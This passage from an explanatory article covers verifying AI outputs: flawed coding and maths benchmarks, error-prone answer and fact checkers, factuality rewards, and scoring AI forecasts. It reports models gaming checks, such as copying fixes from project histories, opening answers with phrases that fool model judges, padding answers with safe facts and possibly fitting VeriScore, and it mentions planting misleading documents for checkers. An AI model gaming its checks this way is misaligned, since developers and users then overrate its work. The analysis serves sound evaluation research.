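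The best models had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, only 70% are sound, so the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and models may have already known some answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories. On the older benchmark, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted. It had apparently remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A copied fix may be good code, so the tests can correctly pass it even though the score then overstates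 how well the model programs.

Answer keys have similar problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 and removed another 12, or 42% of the set in total. An AI-assisted review, announced a month earlier in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, had flagged fatal errors in about a third. When a key is wrong, a comparison program rejects correct answers and accepts any that repeat the mistake. Developers train models on far more problems than a benchmark like this one contains, and probably check each one less carefully.

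### Checkers that misjudge answers

Even with a correct answer key, a program has to recognise the right answer however it is written. A simple text comparison would reject 12/36 when the key is 1/3, and "£1,169.18 a month" or "£14,030 a year" when the key is "£1,169". Better programs handle fractions and units, but people can write an answer in more ways than a programmer is likely to anticipate.

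Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one set of training problems in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejected, could be much lower or higher, depending on how many answers it passed. Suppose it checked 1,000 answers and everything it passed was correct. If it passed 900, it wrongly rejected 38 of 938 correct answers, or 4%. If it passed only 100, it wrongly rejected 342 of 442, or 77%.

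Using a language model as the checker helps with unusual formats but introduces other errors. Cai and colleagues also cite tests in which such checkers, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model in training could learn to open every answer that way, as the model in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to write "python".

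False negatives mainly slow training down, because the model gets no credit for some of its correct answers. It may also learn to write answers in the format the checker accepts, which is mostly harmless.

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards to correct for them. Cai and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide the result by the reward gap. With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, an answer that passes earns about 1.12 and one that fails earns about −0.06. On average, true answers then earn exactly 1 and false ones earn 0. A second method needs only the false-negative rate, which the researchers estimate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. In their experiments, both methods did better than uncorrected training and nearly as well as training without verifier errors. However, the models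 they trained had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The first method also becomes unstable when the verifier is so poor that the reward gap is close to zero.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/36 into 1/6, which is wrong. A program that compares final answers would pass the first attempt, and outcome-based training would then make every step in that attempt more likely, including the crossing out.

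Varied problems give some protection, because a bad method that works on one problem will usually fail on another. They don't help against a method that happens to work on every problem in the training set, or against false remarks that don't affect the answer. Suppose the assistant correctly calculates a loan payment of £1,169 but adds that the payment will shrink as the borrower pays off the loan. This is false at a fixed rate, because the total payment stays the same and only the interest portion shrinks. A checker that tests only the final figure would still give full marks. A proof checker examines every step, but it can't check the explanation the assistant writes for the borrower.

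### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. For these, a mathematician can run the checker and then concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the intended result. For the others, a specialist has to follow the whole argument. If this took a week per manuscript, one person would need nearly fourteen years to read all 722, and no single person knows all the fields involved.

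The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, so at least 2.4% of the manuscripts needed changes within a day. The true share may be higher, since few people can have read many of them by then. News reports disagree about who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

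In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs that Lean has not checked contain errors, possibly serious ones. The article also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell argues in the same article that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. This would have spared referees some work, but it would also have kept promising unchecked ideas from people who could use them.

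Unclear writing makes some proofs even harder for people to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Asking took little effort, but the answer is only one model's assessment of another model's proof. A referee can't approve a proof they can't follow, but it can still pass Lean if somebody formalises it.

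A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. Scientific American reports that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Lean can confirm that step without any information about who thought of it first, so checking whether the theorem is original requires a literature search.

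## Current facts: claims that records and documents can settle

Most of the facts that people ask about are written down somewhere, though no formula or test suite can check them. Examples include today's Bank Rate, a minister's name, a train fare and the population of Leeds. To check such a claim, a person or a program finds a document and compares the claim with it. This takes more work than running a calculation and goes wrong more often, but it works for far more of the claims people make.

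### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose the assistant tells the borrower that Bank Rate is 5.25%. An automated checker extracts the claim, adds today's date, and turns it into search queries, such as "Bank of England Bank Rate October 2026". A search engine returns passages, and a language model compares them with the claim and gives one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) calls the part that searches the retriever and the part that judges the claim the verifier.

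In 2024, Jerry Wei (not the Wei of verifier's law) and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, which applied the method to long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it used GPT-3.5 and Google Search. SAFE split an answer into single facts, rewrote each so that it made sense on its own, dropped any that seemed irrelevant, and ran up to five searches on each of the rest. Its developers reported that it agreed with paid crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. They examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76.

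*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested SAFE on 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of three people on 84.5% of them. Run one step at a time, it took 29 minutes per answer and cost $0.49, or about a cent per fact for an answer with fifty facts. The paper's own checker tries Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the fact. It reached 89.3% agreement and cost $0.07 per answer. An older checker, FActScore, reached only 70%, largely because it uses one Wikipedia page. It rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the page it used, on the actor Lanny Flaherty, didn't mention the director.

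### How often the verdict is right

Biographies are fairly easy to check, since one sentence on one page often settles a claim. In research reports, the evidence for a claim may be spread over several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from such reports, all written by AI agents. SAFE, running on the newer GPT-4.1, got 55.9% right. About 61% of the claims were true according to the benchmark, so a program that approved every claim would have scored higher than SAFE.

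The error rates and reward gaps below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues published.

| Checker | Accuracy | True claims rejected | False claims passed | Reward gap | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | 20% | 0.21 | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | 78% | 0.21 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 12% | 24% | 0.64 | $1.16 |

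SAFE reads only search-engine snippets and tends to reject a claim when none of them match. GPT-Researcher, an AI research agent that the researchers repurposed as a checker, accepts nearly any claim if it finds a document on roughly the same subject. Their accuracy differs by 13 points, but their reward gap is the same, so by the simple formula a model would learn about equally well from either. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own tool, does much better because it queries each document again about the details. It costs $1.16 a claim, however, so a million checks would cost $1.16 million. Checking ten related claims together lowers the cost to $0.21 a claim, but also lowers the accuracy to 76.3%.

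DeepFact-Eval also had an advantage on this benchmark because experts had revised the labels over several rounds after looking at proposals from three AI agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval. It did well on other people's benchmarks too, matching 84.6% of the labels on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Huang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed many to ambiguous claims or faulty labels, which raised their estimates of its accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%.

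People also make many errors on such claims. The researchers gave specialists with PhD-level training claims from reports in their own field, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the 143 right. The researchers had altered 120 of these to make them false, so the specialists must have accepted at least 33 false ones. After three rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts and reasons, the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from having seen the same claims before, but the specialists adopted many of the agents' correct verdicts and rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

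Claims that circulate in public are even harder to check with programs that must use little computing power. A 2025 competition on real-world claims required checkers to use open models and finish each claim in under a minute (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), scored 0.33 out of 1 and took 54 seconds a claim. A correct verdict earned credit only if its evidence was also close enough to what human fact-checkers had used, so the score doesn't mean that 33% of the verdicts were correct.

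### What a supported verdict means

"Supported" means that some text the search found agrees with the claim, which doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. In *Peerify* (2026), automated labels for claims from peer reviews matched the human consensus on 90.5% of objective claims and 90.1% of subjective ones. The labels could match about equally often on both because they record how well the evidence supports a reviewer's claim, not whether the reviewer's opinion is right.

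Text can agree with a claim because both repeat the same mistake, so counting sources helps only if their authors established the claim independently. For about ten years, Wikipedia credited the electric toaster to Alan MacMasters, a Scottish inventor whom some students had made up as a joke. Newspapers and books copied the story. A checker that looked for several sources would have found them and approved the claim more confidently than if it had found only one.

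Documents may disagree because they define the same term differently. For October 2022, the Office for National Statistics put British inflation at 11.1% on the Consumer Prices Index and 14.2% on the older Retail Prices Index. A checker that retrieves only one of these figures will reject a claim that uses the other. It should ask which index the speaker meant or report the conflict, but current systems are poor at this. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) notes that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on claims where the evidence was conflicting or insufficient.

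Pages also go out of date. VitaminC, a dataset that *Ev2R* (2024) uses, contains about 400,000 pairs of claims and passages from successive revisions of Wikipedia articles. One version of a sentence supports the claim, and a nearly identical version refutes it. A checker with an old copy of the page can read it correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

Someone may also plant misleading text for a checker to find. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies how misleading documents lead AI research agents to false conclusions. One of its procedures has a model search for corroboration to judge whether a document is real, and warns it that synthetic documents often carry plausible but forged web addresses. This should catch a single invented study, but it would work less well against an invented figure repeated on twenty websites, since each copy would corroborate the others. The same problem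 could arise without a deceiver, if people publish articles written by a model and a checker later finds the model's errors in them.

Even with the right document, a checker can reach the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The search found the sentence that contradicts it, and the model's written reasoning correctly identified the claim as false, but its output gave the verdict as "supported". A safety rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported the claim.

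To find out how common such errors are, the researchers gave their checker small collections that held the evidence for 228 claims. It retrieved all the evidence for 226 of them, but its accuracy was only 65% to 81%, depending on the dataset. With the full collections, which included 5.4 million Wikipedia pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not restore it. When they sent the same 293 requests twice, 20 verdicts changed. The main model had only 9 billion parameters, so a leading model would probably do better. But ten models from eight families, the largest with 122 billion parameters, also withheld verdicts or gave verdicts that the safety rules overturned.

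### Today's Bank Rate and a broken light

The Bank of England sets Bank Rate and publishes it on its website, so a reader can check the figure at its source instead of relying on a secondhand account, such as an encyclopedia, that may have it wrong. Bank Rate is also a number, and the fact-checkers in the National Press Foundation's *Fact-Checkers Search for Reality* count hard numbers among the easiest things to check.

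An open web search could still give the wrong Bank Rate. The rate stood at 5.25% from August 2023 until 1 August 2024, and many articles from that year still give the figure in the present tense. A checker that searches for "Bank Rate is 5.25%" will tend to retrieve those articles because they match the claim best. Leaving the number out of the query helps, but going straight to the Bank of England's own page is better. The rate normally changes only after one of the Bank's eight scheduled meetings a year, so the checker can store the verdict and look again after the next one. One visit to the page would settle the claim for every borrower who asked before that meeting, so each check would take almost no work on average.

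In training, the developer also has to record the date of each question. Otherwise the model might be marked wrong for giving today's rate if the stored answer is last year's. A model without search can't report a change made after its training ended, but it can give the latest rate in its training data, with the date.

Suppose the assistant tells the borrower, "Your current deal has an early repayment charge of 2%." The charge is written in the borrower's mortgage offer, which is in a drawer or an email account, so an automated web search will find nothing about this borrower. It may find the lender's general terms, but those could give a different figure because they apply to an earlier or later product. With the borrower's permission, checking the offer itself takes a minute.

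"The light on your staircase has been broken since Monday" is different because there may be no document that records it. A neighbour could confirm that the light is broken by flicking the switch, but the date depends on somebody's memory. The assistant would know about it only if the borrower had mentioned it. Searching more of the web wouldn't help, and the right verdict is "not enough information".

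The effect of an "inconclusive" verdict on training depends on how the developer scores it. Huang and colleagues merged "inconclusive" with "contradictory" to get a simple pass or fail, which is common in this field. In training, such a score would treat the true claim about the light like an invented one, and the model could learn to avoid details of the user's life that no website records. Scoring the claim as neutral avoids this, but then the model could invent unrecorded details without penalty. The claim about the light is better checked against the borrower's own message, which at least shows whether the assistant repeated it correctly.

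### 12,681 claims and the number 50

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that tried to change their minds about a policy. People who received no warning moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. To check whether it had persuaded them with false information, the researchers used a checker built by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. GPT-4o extracted 12,681 claims from the conversations, and a version of the same model with web search gave each a veracity score from 0 to 100.

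Of the chatbot's claims, 95.7% scored above 50, which the study counts as accurate, and 70% scored 90 or more. In the earlier experiments, 62% of GPT-4o's claims counted as accurate under the same persuasion instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the web also changed between the two studies.

That left 545 claims at 50 or below, and 284 of them scored exactly 50. Only 12 scored between 21 and 49, while 241 scored zero. If 50 were the middle of a smooth scale, there should be more scores just below it. The model seems to have used 50 as a separate category, although Hackenburg and colleagues told it only that 0 means completely inaccurate and 100 means completely accurate.

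A score of 50 could therefore mean that half of a compound claim is right, that two reliable sources disagree, that the claim is too vague, or that the search found nothing. A half-right claim needs splitting, a vague one needs rewording, and a claim that no page covers needs some other kind of evidence. Under the study's threshold, all 284 count as inaccurate. Leaving them out would raise the headline accuracy rate only from 95.7% to 97.9%, but including them more than doubles the number of apparent falsehoods, from 261 to 545. The checking model had to write a short justification for each score, so somebody could read and sort the 284 justifications in a day or two.

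The checker's validation doesn't settle the matter. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages from the earlier experiments, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's, so the model ranked messages in much the same order as the people did. But the correlation is weak evidence about individual claims at the midpoint, and it could be just as high if the model consistently rated messages ten points too high. Accurate conversations can also be unbalanced, because a chatbot can argue for one side using only true claims that favour it.

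### How far people agree, and how long they take

Human verdicts are the usual standard for judging automated checkers, but professional fact-checkers don't always agree. Chloe Lim found modest agreement between PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on the roughly one statement in ten that both had checked, according to the abstract published on Marginal Revolution. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two organisations on statements Donald Trump made as president. The *Post* had covered 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was, and almost completely on whether it was false.

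In a comparison of PolitiFact with Snopes, 228 pairs of ratings differed at first, but nearly all the conflicts disappeared once the researchers allowed for different scales, wording, emphasis and dates. Fact-checkers seem to agree well about facts but less well about whether an exaggeration deserves "half true" or "mostly false". Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating an editorial method, not a scientific one. A developer who wants consistent verdicts would do better to ask whether a precise claim is true than for a grade.

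The time people take to check a claim varies enormously. Those who labelled claims for *MUCH* (2025), a test of language models in several languages, got through roughly 350 an hour, or one every ten seconds or so, which leaves little time to search for anything. Labelling the whole set would have taken about 100 hours, so the researchers had language models do it for around $50, or less than a fifth of a cent per claim. DeepFact's 944 claims took over 400 hours of expert work across all the rounds, or about 25 minutes each. At $60 an hour, that would cost $25 a claim.

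### Rewarding long answers for being right

A training run requires thousands of whole answers to be checked quickly. Early attempts scored answers in advance, and some simplified the checks to save money. *FactAlign* (2024), for instance, replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia when evaluating its models. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, instead checked answers during training. It used VeriScore, a later relative of SAFE, and ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time per check from two minutes to under five seconds. The model wrote four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. Checking 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at the old speed and less than one day at the new speed, which required 32 powerful graphics processors.

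The reward for a properly formatted answer was

*reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W*

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search supports. W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the one that the untrained model gave, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Without these two terms, an answer with ten claims, all supported, earns 0.91, and one with 45 supported claims out of 50 earns 0.88. The shorter answer wins even though the longer one contains far more correct information.

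Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
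| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best factual scores did worst with the judge. It had learned to pad its answers with safe general facts. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely stopped the padding, and the researchers chose that version, with no weight on detail, as their main model.

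Before the reward training, the researchers had the model imitate whichever of its own ten answers had the highest share of supported claims. Accuracy rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Shortening answers is not purely a trick, because shorter answers are more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that 94.5% of the facts in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies were correct, compared with 90.5% in its 500-word ones, mainly because the model ran out of facts it could recall reliably. A reward for accuracy alone therefore favors answers that stop early, even when the reader wants the rest.

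About a third of the main model's claims still lacked support after training, though some of those may be true claims that the search missed. The final test used the original version of VeriScore, so training and testing relied on nearly the same checker. The model could have learned to score well on VeriScore in ways that have little to do with truth. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they didn't have people check the results because they estimated it would cost about $4 an answer.

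Later work has tried to make the reward faster or simpler to compute. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no searches during training. It prepares checklists of facts and trains reward models beforehand, which takes about 20 hours. Scoring then takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. But a checklist written in advance can't reflect a later change in Bank Rate, and a reward model can make the same mistakes as the model it scores.

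*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with the Meta reward and with a reward that retrieves documents, then passes or fails the whole answer. Pass-or-fail scoring removes any benefit from padding, since each extra fact is another chance to fail. It can also penalize long answers too heavily. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random and one rejection fails the answer, an answer with five true claims passes 77% of the time and one with forty passes only 13% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by failing an answer only when a document contradicts it, but then invented claims that no document mentions will pass.

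## Predictions that come true or false by a set date

The assistant also told the borrower that rates would fall. A public record could settle that in a year, but only if the prediction is precise enough. Most careful forecasts also give probabilities, which a single outcome can't prove right or wrong.

### Writing a question that can resolve

A checkable prediction needs a date, a source, a threshold and a rule for odd cases. "Rates will fall" has none of these. A forecaster could ask instead:

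*Will Bank Rate, as the Bank of England's website gives it at 5 p.m. on 7 October 2027, be lower than it was at 5 p.m. on 7 October 2026? If the Bank has replaced the single rate with a range, use the middle of the range. If it no longer sets a rate, cancel the question.*

The hour matters because the Bank of England announces its decisions at noon, so a morning reader and an evening reader could see different figures. The threshold is last year's rate, and an unchanged rate counts as a no. The rule about ranges is useful because the US Federal Reserve already sets a range, and the Bank of England has renamed its main rate several times.

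*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes a "clairvoyance test" for such wording. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. The researchers asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring a weapon, so they counted it as a nuclear power only from its tests in 1998. Because critics could argue for an earlier date, they rescored the forecasts with one, and the five-year scores didn't change.

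A question with a clear date and threshold can still lack the data needed to settle it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The answer was a 7% chance, with a note that the country doesn't routinely count colds. The question may therefore never be resolved, in which case the forecast could be scored only against some substitute measure.

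Numerical predictions also need a stated tolerance. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was worded without a tolerance, so it counts as right if an error of up to 5% is allowed, but wrong if it had to be accurate to the nearest hundred million.

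### Why honest probabilities get the best score

The Brier score is the usual way to grade a probability. It is

*score = (f − x)²*

where f is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose the true chance of the event is p. The forecaster's average score is then

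*p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The last term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and doesn't depend on the forecast. The forecaster controls only (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

Many natural scores fail to reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities. Suppose a developer penalised the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. For an event with an 80% chance, an honest forecaster would lose 0.32 on average and one who claimed certainty would lose only 0.20, so a model trained on this penalty would learn to exaggerate. Counting a forecast as correct whenever it falls on the right side of 50% gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same credit.

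The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if something the forecaster called impossible happens. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this score for forecasts of catastrophes, where confident errors do the most harm.

### Why one outcome says so little

Let the true chance that Bank Rate will be lower in a year be 80%. One forecaster says 80% and another says 70%.

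| | Rate is lower (80% of the time) | Rate isn't lower (20% of the time) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for saying 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Score for saying 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Loss from saying 70% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

The worse forecaster gets the better score one time in five. On questions of this kind, the forecaster who says 70% loses by an average of 0.01 per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.08 ÷ √n. The expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, when √n is 16, or n is 256.

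Even with 256 questions, the measured gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time by chance. Reaching it four times in five would require about 516 questions. Ten percentage points is also a large difference between forecasters. A five-point difference would require 1,024 questions instead of 256, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

These figures assume that each outcome is independent of the others. Bank Rate, mortgage rates, government bond yields and house prices all depend partly on inflation, so ten questions about them provide much less information than ten unrelated questions. If the questions come in groups of ten and outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the forecasters need about 950 questions instead of 256.

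Rare events also raise the number of questions needed. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 2%, it takes about 1,600 questions to show the error. At 0.1% and 0.2%, it takes about 16,000. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the Brier score, where lower is better, rewards skill on such events. Its example has 50 questions with even odds and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but guesses 50% on the rest scores 0.125. One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-odds questions gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

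### Training on questions that have already resolved

Training a model on forecasts is impractical if the developer has to wait a year to find out whether each one came true. Developers usually avoid the wait by taking a model whose training text ends in, say, mid-2024 and asking it about events from later that year. In principle, the training text doesn't contain the outcomes, so the model still has to forecast them. The developer already has the outcomes, so a program can score each forecast at once.

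Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to predict the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They went through the questions in date order and used each only once, because repeated passes made the model memorise the outcomes. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

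The test used 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The trained model's forecasts below combine seven runs.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the accuracy gap between a small model and the prediction market, and made the model more accurate than o1, then a leading model. In a simulation, $433 of bets based on its forecasts made a profit of $52, nearly all of it on questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. So the forecasts contained information that the market price lacked on the most uncertain questions, although the market was more accurate overall.

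Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities differ from actual frequencies. If events that a forecaster rates at 70% happen 70% of the time, the error is zero. A forecaster can have low calibration error without being skilled. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone predict the winner. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, and 0.5% to the others is more useful but has a worse calibration error. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead of the first, at 0.0085 to 0.0099.

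The details of training matter more here than in mathematics. The standard method compares a group of answers to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Turtel and colleagues found that this division made the model very overconfident, with 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%. It gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties for that.

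Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive in *AlphaBet* why the division does this. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers cluster around 80%. If the event happens, answers of 78% and 82% earn nearly the same score. If it doesn't, their scores differ four times as much, which is how the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. Dividing by the variation in scores removes this extra penalty by making the two differences equal. By their formula, training with large groups of answers would then pull the model towards about 94%, and further still after it reached that point.

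They also let the model search an archive of news articles, choose what to read, and forecast the same event on several dates. They scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. After the model trained on 1,028 Polymarket events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These questions often have more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so the numbers aren't comparable with those in the table. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771 on the first benchmark, only slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.731.

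Other results from 2026 are similar. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small open model trained on about 2,100 questions outperformed every frontier model in its comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5% of the running cost. As in Turtel and colleagues' simulation, the gains came where the market was unsure. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training an open OpenAI model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the test, on a scale where always guessing 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Without background from the company's own research system, the model gained 3 points instead of 7.

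The choice among proper scores seems to matter less than using one. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared several as training rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 unseen questions. All of the trained models did better than the untrained model. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. Mantic found training with the Brier score more stable, possibly because its penalties can't exceed 1.

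### How AI forecasters compare with people

At the start of 2026, the best human forecasters still outperformed AI models. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, by 11 points in the first and 20 in the last. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that AI models were "not better than the pros yet" and projected that they would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

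The gap closed sooner than that on some measures. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were exceptionally accurate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, so a gap that size would be unremarkable between equally good forecasters. This doesn't show that they are equal, because even a real difference is hard to detect with too few questions. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from betting and forecasting websites, which often need judgement about one-off events.

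The institute last asked the superforecasters for predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute concedes the point and plans a new round of human predictions for autumn 2026.

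Another problem is that the AI systems receive the market price along with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, recalculated the scores as of 11 August to see who improved on that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, if all 527 had merely matched the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by chance at the usual one-in-twenty standard. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Both could therefore rank near the top on the market questions without adding much to what bettors already knew.

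On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A single win could be luck, especially since a contestant can raise the chance of coming first by betting boldly on a few outcomes that affect many questions. Three places in the top five are harder to explain that way. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* still calls recent tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Its writer works with one of the AI companies and so has reason to claim more, which gives his caution some weight.

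The best AI systems now seem to forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of question that tournaments ask. Their performance is less certain on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still expect top superforecasters to be ahead.

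### How a backtest can flatter a forecaster

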